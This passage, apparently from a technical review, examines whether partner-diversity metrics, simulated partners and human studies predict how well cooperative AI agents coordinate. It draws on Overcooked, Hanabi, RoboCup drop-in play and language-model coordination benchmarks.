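The score is averaged over states and agents. It is 0 if all the agents would act alike and 1 if no two would ever choose the same action. It works in any game and doesn't require a list of events. Like the other measures of behaviour, it can count superficial differences, and McKee and colleagues acknowledge that different actions may lead to identical outcomes.

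Larger populations were more diverse in every game, but they trained better agents in only two. In Overcooked, agents from larger populations earned significantly more when paired with agents from other populations (p = 0.008). In Capture the Flag, where the researchers also trained populations of 16, skill rose steadily on the Elo scale used in chess:

| Population size | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
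| Elo rating | 751 | 936 | 1042 | 1123 | 1145 |

Under the standard Elo formula, a population of two agents has an expected score of 74% against a population of one, but a population of sixteen has an expected score of only 53% against a population of eight. In HarvestPatch and Traffic Navigation, population size had no detectable effect on the agents' rewards (p = 1.0 in both), although diversity had risen there too.

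McKee and colleagues varied population size and measured the resulting diversity, but did not vary diversity directly. The gains in Overcooked and Capture the Flag could therefore come from greater diversity or from some other effect of training with more partners. The other two games are more informative about the metric, because action variation rose substantially in them while performance stayed the same.

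Varied partners may teach an agent something only if the game has several useful responses. Wang and colleagues found support for this when they used ZSC-Eval to compare training methods. In the Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages kitchens, agents trained only by self-play already did well, and the methods were hard to tell apart. The differences between methods grew when they added more recipes to three kitchens. Populations of 24 or 36 had a clear advantage over populations of 12 only in the kitchens with several recipes.

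### Choosing partners by how predictable they are

A developer can also choose training partners that differ in how predictable they are, rather than in what they do. Nguyen, Le and colleagues take this approach in *Diversifying Training Pool Predictability for Zero-shot Coordination*. They argue that an agent trained with predictable partners forms fixed habits, while one trained with random partners learns to do the whole task alone.

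Their method trains agents by self-play while a separate network, the observer, learns to predict what each agent will do next. An agent's predictability is the average of

log p(next action) + log p(next intention),

where p is the probability that the observer gave to what actually happened. A simpler version uses only the action. If the observer gives the right action a probability of 0.9, that action adds −0.11 to the total, while a probability of 0.2 adds −1.61. The method groups saved agents by predictability in a memory with 36 places. When the memory is full, each new agent replaces the oldest one in the largest group.

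Nguyen and colleagues tested their agents in two Overcooked kitchens with models trained to imitate human play. The version that predicts both actions and intentions averaged 276.8 in Asymmetric Advantages and 114.4 in Coordination Ring. The best of the four earlier methods, Szot and colleagues' classifier, averaged 254.6 and 105.3, and Fictitious Co-Play averaged 229.3 and 88.5. The action-only version beat all four earlier methods in Asymmetric Advantages, with 260.9, but in Coordination Ring it averaged 102.8, slightly less than MEP and the classifier. With three scripted cooks, the two new versions averaged 309.1 and 307.1, and the classifier averaged 298.0.

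These gains may come from having fewer beginners in the population rather than from variety in predictability. Fictitious Co-Play's population had 12 beginners among its 36 partners. Nguyen and colleagues used a memory that favours recent agents, so their populations had only seven beginners, or five in the version with intentions. They say this let the agent concentrate on partners with more complex behaviour. Testing a population with equally few beginners, but with its other members chosen at random, would separate the two explanations.

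Selecting by predictability also does not help find missing conventions. Two partners who head for different rooms can be equally predictable. They would then belong to the same group, and the memory might keep only the more recent one. The final population contains only conventions that self-play happened to find.

### A less diverse population with a better agent

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* compares several training methods and reports how diverse each method's partners were. Its method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), trains partners by self-play across a large range of computer-generated kitchens, then trains an agent with those partners across the same range. CECP builds on *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025), which reported that practice with a single partner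 in many environments can prepare an agent for many new partners.

The researchers measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between eight partners from each method. Across the five standard kitchens, CECP's partners had the lowest average divergence and CoMeDi's the highest. The table also includes the two kitchens used in games with people.

| Kitchen | CECP | Fictitious Co-Play | MEP | CoMeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
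| Coordination Ring | 0.245 | 0.384 | 0.409 | 0.456 |
| Counter Circuit | 0.334 | 0.377 | 0.366 | 0.493 |
| Average of five kitchens | 0.299 | 0.309 | 0.336 | 0.429 |

Each of the 73 people was assigned one of these two kitchens and played one game with an agent from each of six methods, in random order. CECP's agents scored significantly higher than those of every other method, although their training partners had the lowest divergence in both kitchens. People also rated CECP's agents as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in the way. CECP had the highest average return when separately trained agents played together and when agents played with models of human play, even though its agents had never trained in the five standard kitchens.

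This is good evidence that a low divergence score does not rule out a good agent. It is weaker evidence about the effect of partner diversity, because CECP's agents also trained in far more kitchens and had an extra network module that predicts the next state of the game. The scores also don't exactly describe the partners the agents trained with, because each agent trained with six partners plus earlier saved versions of them.

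The study also measures the divergence between the two most similar partners in each population, which can reveal duplicates that an average hides. In Forced Coordination, MEP's population as a whole scored 0.200, but its closest pair scored only 0.005, so at least two of its eight partners were almost identical. CECP's closest pair in that kitchen scored 0.127. This measure still shows only whether two partners act alike, not whether an agent needs to respond to them differently.

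Results from a simpler game suggest that agents trained in varied environments still need varied training partners. Two players earned a reward by both reaching the same goal, out of two, and staying there. When the partners and goal locations were new, an agent trained by self-play across environments earned about half as much reward as CECP's agent. The self-play agent had done well in new locations with a familiar partner, so its difficulty was mainly with new partners. But CECP's agent also had the prediction module, so varied partners may explain only part of its advantage.

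### Why more partners help less with experts

Larger populations may also add the wrong kind of partner. In ZSC-Eval, Wang and colleagues split the evaluation partners at their median self-play score into a moderate lower half and an expert upper half. Agents from all the main methods scored lower on BR-Prox, which measures closeness to the best response, with expert partners than with moderate ones. Larger training populations also improved results less with expert partners.

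Wang and colleagues suggest that current methods do not generate enough varied experts, even when the population grows. Fictitious Co-Play, for example, saves three versions of each partner, only one of them fully trained, so growing the population from 12 to 36 adds only eight experts. If those eight use conventions already present in the population, the agent learns little from them. Wang and colleagues report that Fictitious Co-Play did not improve when its population grew from 24 to 36, which they attribute to its lack of a direct incentive for diversity.

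Moderate partners might also be easier to cover because an agent can often work well with a weak cook by doing most of the cooking itself, and this one response serves many weak cooks. Skilled cooks can score much higher with a partner who fits their way of dividing the work, so an agent that cooks alone falls further short of the best response. A population with little variety may therefore prepare an agent for many weak partners, while preparing it for experts depends on whether the population includes the right conventions.

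### A missing response or a failure to learn it

Poor results with experts could also mean that the agent did not learn enough from the partners it had. Let B(T) again be the set of best responses that the agent can learn from a training population T. The return that the agent misses with a stranger p then has two parts:

J(BR(p), p) − J(π, p) = [ J(BR(p), p) − max_{b in B(T)} J(b, p) ] + [ max_{b in B(T)} J(b, p) − J(π, p) ].

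The first bracket is the return lost because the population did not teach a suitable response. The second is the return lost because the agent did not learn the response properly or did not use it. Suppose the best possible return with a stranger is 100 and the agent earns 40. If the best response in B(T) earns 95, the population accounts for 5 of the missing 60 points and the agent's learning for the other 55. If the best response earns only 45, the population accounts for 55 and the agent's learning for 5. More varied partners can reduce only the first loss, and may increase the second by making training harder.

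The training budgets make the second kind a serious possibility. ZSC-Eval trained agents for 50 million steps with 12 partners and 100 million with 36. If an agent meets its partners equally often, its practice with each falls from about 4.2 million steps to 2.8 million. The improvement with experts could therefore be weak partly because agents had less time to learn to work with each partner. Hedayatian and colleagues trained their agents for 50 million steps, or about 1.4 million per partner in a population of 36, which is half of what ZSC-Eval allowed. This may have been particularly hard on agents whose partners were unusually varied.

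CECP provides clearer evidence of a failure to learn. When the researchers removed the module that predicts the next state, performance with separately trained agents fell clearly, even though the training population was the same. To predict the next state, an agent has to anticipate its partner's move as well as changes in the kitchen. With the module, the agent's internal activity contained information about its partner's skill, which became easier to read as the game went on. The agent also adjusted its play to that skill. In one position in Coordination Ring, it put its onion in the nearest pot when its partner was well trained, but chose another pot that needed only one more onion when its partner was weaker.

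It is also unclear whether the quality-diversity population lacked the right partners or its agent failed to learn from them. The agent's negative partner-modelling score suggests it had not learned to adjust even to its training partners. Training a separate response to each of those partners, then pairing the responses with ZSC-Eval's evaluation partners, would show which explanation is right.

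## Do diversity scores and simulated partners predict results with people?

Most of the experiments in the last section tested agents with other programs. A developer who uses results like these to prepare an agent for people relies on at least one of three claims:

- The simulated partners behave like people.
- The simulated partners rank agents in the same order as people do.
- An agent trained on a population with a higher diversity score does better with people.

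Evidence that simulated partners cover what people do is not evidence that they rank agents in the same order as tests with people. Suppose that two players each choose room A or room B, and score 1 if they choose the same room and 0 otherwise. People choose A 90% of the time, while the simulated partners split evenly. An agent that always chooses A scores 0.9 on average with people and 0.5 with the simulated partners. An agent that follows its partner, but misreads one partner in five, scores 0.8 with both. The simulated partners make every choice that people make, but the second agent scores higher with them and the first scores higher with people.

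Wang and colleagues tested whether simulated partners rank agents as people do. Human studies of Fictitious Co-Play and a newer method, TALENTS, compared whole training methods, so they provide only indirect evidence about diversity scores. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* measured partner diversity and tested the agents with people. Its best agents had the least diverse training partners, but they had also trained in far more kitchens than the other agents.

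### How well ZSC-Eval's rankings match people's

For ZSC-Eval, Wang and colleagues recruited 152 people through a university platform and kept valid data from 145. Each person played 14 games of about a minute, one with each of seven agents in each of two Overcooked kitchens. The order was random, and people could tell the agents apart only by the colour of their hats. They also ranked the agents by how well they cooperated, and the rankings broadly agreed with the scores.

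The comparison with simulated partners covers five of the training methods, including COLE, which keeps adding new agents to its population during training. The simulated partners were agents trained by self-play, human proxies (programs trained to imitate recorded human play), and ZSC-Eval's own partners. The table gives the rank of each method and Spearman's correlation with the human ranking. The last column gives the correlation without the self-play method.

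| Kitchen and partners | HSP | MEP | Fictitious Co-Play | COLE | Self-play | Correlation | Without self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring: people | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – | – |
| ZSC-Eval | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Human proxies | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Self-play agents | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Counter Circuit: people | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – | – |
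| ZSC-Eval | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Human proxies | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 | −0.80 |

ZSC-Eval's partners clearly predicted rankings with people better than self-play agents did. In Counter Circuit, COLE ranked first with self-play agents but fourth with people. The advantage of ZSC-Eval's partners over human proxies is less certain, because the two gave the same ranking in Coordination Ring and differed in Counter Circuit only in the order of HSP and MEP.

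Having 145 participants makes each agent's average score more reliable, but the correlations still come from only five methods in two kitchens. Self-play also scored lowest with every partner, which makes the agreement look stronger than it is. A random ordering of the other four methods would reach a correlation of at least 0.80 about 17% of the time.

The results ease the earlier worry that ZSC-Eval favours agents trained by HSP. In Counter Circuit, ZSC-Eval and people both ranked HSP first, though in Coordination Ring ZSC-Eval ranked it one place higher than people did.

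None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the BR-Div determinant, which ZSC-Eval uses to select its partners. Wang and colleagues compared this selection with one based on the partners' own behaviour, but only on which gave more variety. The agreement between ZSC-Eval's results and results with people could instead come from the altered rewards, the removal of partners who never deliver a soup, or the addition of less skilled versions.

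A developer could separate these explanations without new games with people by choosing three equally large sets of partners from the same candidates, one using the BR-Div determinant, one using the partners' own behaviour and one at random. The developer would then rank the same five methods with each set and check which ranking agreed best with the existing human ranking.

### Partners that imitate recorded play

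Carroll and colleagues had already used models of recorded human play as partners for training and testing agents. The usual method, behaviour cloning, treats imitation as a prediction problem. A network q learns to predict the player's action a_t in each recorded state s_t by minimising

−Σ_t log q(a_t|s_t).

The trained network can then play the game by choosing actions according to its predictions. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games of 1,200 steps in each of five kitchens. They used half of the data to train a partner for an agent to practise with, and the other half to train a separate proxy for testing agents.

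A proxy can predict recorded moves well and still be a poor stand-in for a person. Knott, Carroll and colleagues point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) that behaviour cloning gives human-like play only in situations similar to the recorded ones. Errors can build up, because one odd move leads to an unfamiliar state where the next prediction is worse. If a proxy has a 1% chance at each step of making a move that no recorded player would make, it has a 98% chance of making at least one such move in 400 steps. An agent that plays unlike a person can also lead the proxy into unfamiliar states, even if the proxy makes no mistakes.

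A proxy trained on several people's games may also blend their habits. If half the players always walk left round a counter and half always walk right, the proxy may choose a direction at random each time. Knott and colleagues considered training a separate model for each player, but couldn't collect enough games per person. Instead, they trained several models on the same data, changing only the random seed.

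People also adjust to their partners during a game, but Strouse and colleagues' proxy chooses each move from the current state of the kitchen and has no memory of earlier moves. It can step around an agent in its way, but it can't learn that the agent always uses the left pot.

The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), a benchmark based on the card game Hanabi, builds its proxies by combining a large set of human games with reinforcement learning intended to keep the play human-like. It measures how well a model predicts people's moves by cross-entropy, the average of −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the move a person made. The proxies score 0.54 and 0.62 in two sets of results. If these figures use natural logarithms, the proxies typically gave the person's actual move a probability of 0.54 to 0.58.

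This measures resemblance to people more directly than a diversity score does, but it doesn't show whether the proxies rank agents as people would. A proxy might predict most moves correctly and still respond wrongly to an unfamiliar agent's hint at a crucial moment. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* acknowledges that the ultimate test of its proxies is having people play directly with AI agents.

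### Which kinds of variety helped people in 2021

Fictitious Co-Play was an early test of whether an agent could work well with people after training only with programs. Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people online and had each play 20 one-minute games, four in each of five kitchens, with agents in random order. Participants earned a bonus of 10 cents for each soup. After every second game, they said which of their last two partners they preferred.

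The researchers compared four training methods: Fictitious Co-Play, self-play, population play (in which 32 agents train with one another), and training with a behaviour-cloned model of people. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with any of the other agents (p < 0.001). Participants also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each of the others, though their preference for it over the agent trained with the human model was only just significant (p = 0.047).

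The agent trained with the human model did worse than an agent trained with 96 partners from self-play, even though the human model was the partner most directly based on people. This weakens the idea that a training partner only needs to resemble people, but the comparison was uneven. The human model was built from only half of a small set of recordings, and the agent trained with it had no other partner.

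Teams delivered similar numbers of soups with the human-model agent and the population-play agent, but participants significantly preferred the human-model agent (p = 0.003). Testing with a simulated partner would not have shown this preference, even if it predicted the number of soups perfectly.

Strouse and colleagues also trained a version of their agent with only fully trained partners, leaving out the copies saved earlier in training. With the human proxy, this version averaged 4.7 soups a game, down from 10.6. Its teams with people also delivered significantly fewer soups (p < 0.001), so the drop with the proxy matched the direction of the change with people.

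Removing the saved copies cut the population from 96 partners to 32, but population size does not explain the fall. An agent trained with only four self-play partners, or 12 counting their saved copies, averaged 8.4 soups with the proxy. Another version kept the saved copies and also varied the partners' network designs, but its average of 9.9 soups was no improvement on the original.

With the proxy, variety in skill helped a great deal, but variety in network design helped only when the saved copies were missing, raising the average from 4.7 to 7.0. A developer who relied on the BRDiv score might discard the weaker partners that provide the more useful variety, because the score usually falls when they join a population. Strouse and colleagues noticed that people spent much of each game standing still, which fully trained self-play partners rarely do. Practice with less capable partners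 may have prepared the agent for such pauses.

### Three agents from one population

A diversity score describes the training population, but two agents can learn different things from the same partners. For example, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) introduces TALENTS, an agent that works out its partner's strategy during the game, and compares it with two other agents built from the same population.

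For the games with people, that population had 24 partners trained with altered rewards, as in ZSC-Eval. The three agents used these partners in different ways:

- The population best-response agent practised with them directly.
- GAMMA used recordings of their games to train a generative model, a network that can produce new partners similar to the recorded ones. It then practised with those new partners.
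- TALENTS also practised with generated partners, but first sorted the model's strategies into K clusters. It learned which actions to favour with each cluster.

During a game, TALENTS gives every cluster c a weight w_c and acts on the cluster with the highest weight. After the partner takes action a, it updates the weights according to

w_c ← (1 − α) · w_c p_c(a)^η / Σ_j w_j p_j(a)^η + α/K,

where p_c(a) is the probability that cluster c gave to the action. The constant η, set to 0.2, controls how much a single action changes the weights. The last term stops any weight from falling below α/K, so the agent can switch quickly if its partner changes strategy. In one kitchen, where K was 11 and α was 0.4, this minimum was about 0.036.

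The study recruited 119 people, assigned each to one of three kitchens, and had them play a four-minute game with every agent. The kitchens were harder than the usual ones, with two recipes and time limits on orders. The researchers slowed the agents down to match the speed of human players. TALENTS scored significantly higher with people than either of the other agents did. People also rated it higher than the best-response agent for trust and for how smoothly the team worked. The published statistics suggest that the score comparison covered about 86 participants after filtering.

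Any diversity score for the original 24 partners is the same for all three agents, whether it measures the partners' behaviour or their best responses, so it can't predict which agent will do best with people. To predict that, a developer would also need to know how each agent learns from its partners and recognises their strategies.

Partner diversity could still have had an effect, because GAMMA and TALENTS practised with newly generated partners that may have been more varied than the original 24. Testing all three agents after practice with the same generated partners would separate the effect of the partners from that of the learning method, but the study did not do this.

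The researchers chose partners with altered rewards partly because, they said, Wang and colleagues had found that the variety of such partners is closer to that of human teams. But Wang and colleagues' behavioural evidence was that their partners varied more than human proxies and self-play agents, which does not show that the partners resemble people.

With unfamiliar programs as partners, TALENTS did best in two of the three kitchens that were also used in tests with people. In the third, Forced Coordination, it averaged 56.6 points, while the best-response agent averaged 78.5. The reported results with people combine the three kitchens, so they don't show whether that order would have been reversed with human partners.

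*CooT* (2025) also found that people notice when an agent adapts to them. In the study, 36 people each played 32 rounds in Coordination Ring with four agents, including ones trained by HSP and MEP. Half preferred the CooT agent, which adjusts to its partner during play, and many said its coordination improved as they played.

### Rare situations that averages hide

Tests with simulated partners and tests with people can agree on the best agent and still miss the same failures. Knott and colleagues argue that developers should also use unit tests, which software engineers write to check how a program handles specific cases. Each of their tests puts an agent in an Overcooked situation where the right action is clear:

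- A finished soup is on the counter, and the agent should pick it up and deliver it.
- The agent is blocking its partner's path, and it should move out of the way.
- The partner has stopped playing, and the agent should take over its work.

Knott and colleagues ran each test 50 times and compared how often the agent succeeded with its average reward when playing with 20 simulated people. Ten of these were behaviour-cloned models, and ten were planning programs designed to make human-like choices and mistakes.

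None of the trained agents passed more than 65% of the tests. The tests were not unreasonably hard, since one of the planning programs, set to play as well as it could, passed 86% of those on unusual kitchen states and 95% of those on responding to a partner. It also passed 75% of those that require remembering what the partner has done, although it has almost no memory.

Starting some training games from states found in recorded human play made agents pass more tests, but their average reward stayed the same or fell. A developer who looked only at average reward would have rejected this change.

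The average reward also depended on which simulated people Knott and colleagues used. Agents trained with both behaviour-cloned models and planning programs earned more on average than agents trained with behaviour-cloned models alone, but did about equally well on the tests. Knott and colleagues think the reward rose because the evaluation partners were the same mixture of two types. The agents may have been more familiar with those kinds of partner.

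Deliberately increasing diversity did not help either. Knott and colleagues built two populations of planning programs, one with settings hand-picked for maximum variety and one with settings chosen at random. Agents trained on the random population did better. The researchers suspected that too much variety makes the task too hard to learn, but thought larger networks and longer training might solve this. They did not calculate a diversity score or test these agents with people, so the result is only indirect evidence about the metrics.

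Games with people can miss rare failures too. If a situation arises in one game in a thousand, a study the size of the one in TALENTS, where 119 people played three games each, would have about a 30% chance of including it at least once. After a million games in use, the agent would have faced it about a thousand times. Knott and colleagues also found in early trials that people varied so much that comparing agents would have required a very large sample.

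Coverage, as defined earlier, gives little weight to rare partners. A partner met once in a thousand games adds only 0.001, whether failure with that partner means one lost soup or an accident. Unit tests can check for such a failure, but only if someone has anticipated the situation.

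## Does training on generated partners carry over to agents built by other developers?

An agent that works well with people may still fail with another developer's agent. People often pause in Overcooked, while the other developer's agent may work at full speed and depend on a convention that no person would choose. Even skilled agents can clash in this way, as the Hanabi agents did when they read the same colour hint differently.

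Other developers' agents may also be more alike than people are, because many developers use the same published training methods or adapt the same large pretrained model. A few conventions may therefore account for most encounters, and a training population that includes them can reach high coverage more easily. But an update can change every copy of an agent at once. Suppose a training population covers 90% of an agent's encounters, and encounters with one company's robots make up 40 of those 90 percentage points. If an update gives the robots a convention that the population lacks, coverage falls to 50%, although the population's diversity score stays the same.

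### When developers share an algorithm

Research on zero-shot coordination avoids much of this difficulty by assuming that independent developers use the same learning algorithm. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) describe developers who agree on the algorithm but communicate nothing else before their agents meet. Researchers usually simulate this setup by training one implementation with several random seeds and pairing the resulting agents. Real developers would each write their own code, so Wolski and colleagues tested whether differences in implementation matter.

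The researchers trained agents to play Yokai, a recent alternative to Hanabi, using Other-Play. This method, from Hu and colleagues, changes the training objective so that agents can't rely on arbitrary choices between equivalent options. They produced 22 implementations of the method, varying details such as the network design and the learning rate schedule, and trained eight agents with each. They discarded the 11 that did badly in self-play. Among the rest, separately trained agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from a different one.

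This is reassuring, although the published margins of error allow a gap of about 0.3 points. Also, one research team produced all the implementations by changing settings in a single game. Independent developers might interpret the algorithm's description differently, which would probably cause larger differences.

In the lever game with a single 0.9 lever, two Other-Play agents always match because both pull that lever. But an Other-Play agent paired with a self-play agent earns nothing, because self-play always settles on one of the other nine. Other-Play's high cross-play score therefore doesn't predict how well it will do with an agent whose developer chose self-play.

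### Partners from other training methods

*Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) distinguishes intra-algorithm cross-play, where partners come from the same training method with different seeds, from inter-algorithm cross-play, where they come from other methods. Lucas and Allen had already used inter-algorithm tests in 2022. According to Wolski and colleagues, Lucas and Allen paired policies from different zero-shot coordination methods and proposed Any-Play, which includes a reward for distinguishable partners, to improve on existing methods in this setting.

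Testing an agent with partners from several training methods is closer to pairing it with another developer's agent than testing it with partners from a different seed. These tests can show whether a method that rewards diversity produces agents that transfer better, but not whether a higher diversity score predicts better transfer. The result also depends on which methods the researchers include. Suppose five methods supply equal numbers of test partners, and four of them lead to the same convention. An agent that knows only that convention will succeed with 80% of the test partners, even if most developers use the fifth method. BRDiv's tests with partners from other generation methods have the same limitation.

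A larger test comes from Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*. In-context reinforcement learning uses a sequence model that adapts to a new task from the record of its play so far, without any change to its network weights. Jing and colleagues generated 80 training partners with Fictitious Co-Play, BRDiv, L-BRDiv and CoMeDi. They trained a new agent with each partner, recorded its progress from beginner to expert, and used the recordings to train three kinds of model:

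- Algorithm Distillation (AD) predicts the learning agent's next action, so that the model might reproduce the process of improvement.
- The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) predicts what the fully trained agent would do.
- AMAGO-Offline learns to maximise the return, using the same recordings.

The test partners followed hand-written rules and belonged to four families, ranging from cooks who contributed little on their own to cooks who always did the most valuable job available. The researchers tested the models in six familiar kitchens and two new ones, and compared the models with an agent that acts at random. The table gives average returns, which can be negative because this version of Overcooked penalises wrong deliveries.

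| Test | AD | DPT | AMAGO-Offline | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New partners, familiar kitchens | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| New partners, new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

One familiar kitchen greatly affected these averages. AD averaged −7.9 there and DPT −15.9, while the random agent averaged 0. Without that kitchen, AD would average 11.3, DPT 12.0 and the random agent 8.9, so training helped a little elsewhere. In four of the other five kitchens, AD and DPT earned 40 with the most capable partners, but the random agent earned 35 to 40, which suggests that those partners earned nearly all of this on their own. With the two least capable families in the same four kitchens, AD and DPT earned nothing.

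The models also failed to adapt over 100 games with a partner, and their returns in the last 20 games were little better than in the first 20. They did somewhat better in familiar kitchens with new partners trained by reinforcement learning, but still didn't improve much during play. This suggests that the models not only lacked suitable partners in training but also had trouble recognising partners or using what they had learned. The recordings may have contributed, because they included only the first 100 steps of each 400-step game.

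Jing and colleagues argue that success with the hand-written partners requires real inference, because those partners typically chose different actions from the training partners in more than half of the sampled situations. But action disagreement doesn't show that partners require different responses. In the two-room game, P1 and P2 disagree on every move, yet the same response works for both.

The benchmark provides no evidence for or against a diversity metric, because Jing and colleagues combined partners from all four methods into one training set. They could test the metrics by training the same model separately on an equal number of partners from each method, then checking whether the populations with higher diversity scores produced better agents. Even then, the test partners would come from the same research team, and Jing and colleagues acknowledge that their generated partners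 may share weaknesses that independently developed ones would not.

### Robots from different organisations

The RoboCup drop-in competitions tested robots whose developers had worked independently. In RoboCup's Standard Platform League, teams of five identical robots play football, so they compete mainly on software. *Three years of the RoboCup standard platform league drop-in player competition* (Genter, Laue and Stone, 2016) describes a separate event in which the five robots on each side came from different organisations wherever possible. The organisers told the developers not to coordinate and announced the line-ups shortly before each match.

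Robots earned points for their side's results and for teamwork. Human judges rewarded actions such as passing and good positioning, and penalised robots that pushed teammates. The table compares each organisation's rank in the drop-in event with its rank in the main competition, where one organisation programs the whole side.

| Year | Entries | Drop-in games | Correlation between ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
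| 2013 | 6 | 4 | 0.73 |
| 2014 | 23 | 15 | 0.30 |
| 2015 | 27 | 19 | 0.36 |

The main competition resembles self-play, and the drop-in event resembles cross-play between developers. The University of New South Wales team won the main competition in 2014 and 2015 but came ninth in the drop-in event both times. Part of the difference may be noise. Each robot was scheduled for only six to eight drop-in games, some robots never took the field, and judges were often unsure how to apply the criteria. In 2014, the judges' ranking and the ranking by goal difference correlated at only 0.36.

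Genter and colleagues also asked developers how their robots played, which gives a rare description of real deployment partners. Of the 23 organisations that replied in 2015, eight had written special drop-in behaviour and seven used their normal program, often with minor changes. Five sent their robot after the ball regardless of its teammates, and three kept theirs in defence. These strategies could change within a year. The Nao Devils' robot ignored all messages from teammates in 2014 but used those that seemed plausible in 2015.

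Many developers distrusted the messages robots sent each other because the robots often misjudged their own position on the field. The B-Human team's robot compared each teammate's reports of the ball's position with its own observations, and trusted the teammate after several reports matched. Training with partners who always report their position correctly would not teach an agent to make this check, however varied those partners were in other ways.

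In 2015, the five best drop-in players formed a team and lost 5–0 to the main competition's champions, whereas the previous year's team had lost only 4–2. Several of the 2015 players went for the ball at once. Genter and colleagues suggest that their developers, in preparing them for unreliable teammates, had made them too wary to adjust to capable ones.

Four of the top five drop-in players in both years came from the same organisations, all of which had entered a smaller drop-in event in Germany a few months earlier. Practice with other developers' robots may have helped them, but they may also have put more work into the competition. The results are evidence only about transfer, because Genter and colleagues did not compare how diverse each robot's practice partners were.

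### Language-model agents

The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, brought together agents that 25 teams had built around a language model. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) placed the agents in text-based situations such as haggling over fruit, choosing a pub with friends or deciding whether to strike. In some games, one agent joined a group that mostly followed another strategy, while in others copies of the agent formed the majority. The highest-ranked agents also played with one another.

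The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the lowest to the highest possible score in each situation. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline agent. Several participants reported much higher scores in the practice situations than in the final ones, which suggests they had tailored their agents to the practice set. But the situations and the other players had both changed, so this doesn't show how much of the drop was due to unfamiliar partners.

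Every team also had to use the same base model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and could change only the surrounding code, which handled tasks such as memory and calculation. This made the contest fairer but excluded the differences between base models that an agent might encounter in use. The players also had partly conflicting interests, so a low score could reflect poor bargaining or poor coordination. Smith and colleagues did not test whether more varied practice partners led to better agents.

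Base models can behave very differently when interests conflict. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models and found that four from Anthropic cooperated 69–71.5% of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models cooperated only 1.5–6.3%. Coordination rates varied much less, from 0.62 to 0.85, and did not depend systematically on the developer. Differences in willingness to cooperate may therefore matter less when all players share a reward.

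*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models coordinated better on its tasks when they came from the same family, such as successive versions of Llama. A developer who tests an agent only with related models may therefore overestimate how well it will work with models from other families.

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) measured this more directly with six mixed teams of three models, five of which combined models from different families. It compared each team's scores with the average of its three models' scores when each model played with two copies of itself. All six mixed teams scored lower on coordination, by 3.3 percentage points on average. But most scored higher on the basic tasks, and five had total scores within 0.8 points of the comparison average, so a developer who looked only at the total could miss the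 loss of coordination.

The fall is small compared with the one Hu and colleagues found between self-play and cross-play in Hanabi. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) also reports a milder effect in Hanabi. Teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and the rest o4-mini tended to score between the two. Language models may share conventions because they learn from similar text, but the single-model teams also scored well below Hu and colleagues' self-play agents, so their scores had less room to fall. The test covered only one combination of models, and the paper describes the evidence as preliminary.

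*The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tested 32 models on shared mazes and found that a mixed pair's result also depended strongly on which model opened the conversation. Weaker models did much better when a stronger one handled the first few steps. Some models that solved mazes well alone did worse when paired with an identical copy, so a poor result with another developer's model doesn't always mean that the two models' conventions clash.

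These language-model comparisons test finished models, which differ in size, training data and much else, and none measures the diversity of the partners a model trained with. To find out whether a diversity metric predicts success with other developers' agents, researchers would have to train otherwise identical agents on partner populations that score differently on that metric, then pair them with agents that several developers built independently.

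## Can good coverage be had without assumptions about real partners?

Even a metric that passed such a test could mislead a developer whose agent meets the same partners in different proportions. Coverage depends on f(p), how often the agent meets each partner, but a diversity metric doesn't. Two developers who build the same population for the same game get the same diversity score, but one may have good coverage and the other poor because their agents meet different partners.

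### Four conventions and room for two partners

Suppose a game has four conventions, A, B, C and D. Two players earn 1 if they follow the same convention and 0 otherwise, and no partner ever switches conventions. Of the partners the agent will meet, 70% follow A, 25% follow B, 4% follow C and 1% follow D. The developer can train the agent with only two partners.

Two partners with different conventions each earn 1 with their own best response and 0 with the other's. The BRDiv score for any such pair is 3 × 2 − 2 × 0 = 6.

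| Training partners | BRDiv score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | 0.95 |
| A and C | 6 | 0.74 |
| A and D | 6 | 0.71 |
| B and C | 6 | 0.29 |
| B and D | 6 | 0.26 |
| C and D | 6 | 0.05 |
| A and a duplicate of A | 2 | 0.70 |

Coverage ranges from 0.05 to 0.95 among pairs with the same score. The duplicates score 2, but they cover more encounters than three of the pairs that score 6.

A cleverer formula would not solve this. Renaming the conventions leaves the game unchanged, so any metric that doesn't depend on their names must give all six mixed pairs the same score. An event-based metric could distinguish them if the developer listed events that occur only under A and B, but the developer would then be supplying the missing knowledge.

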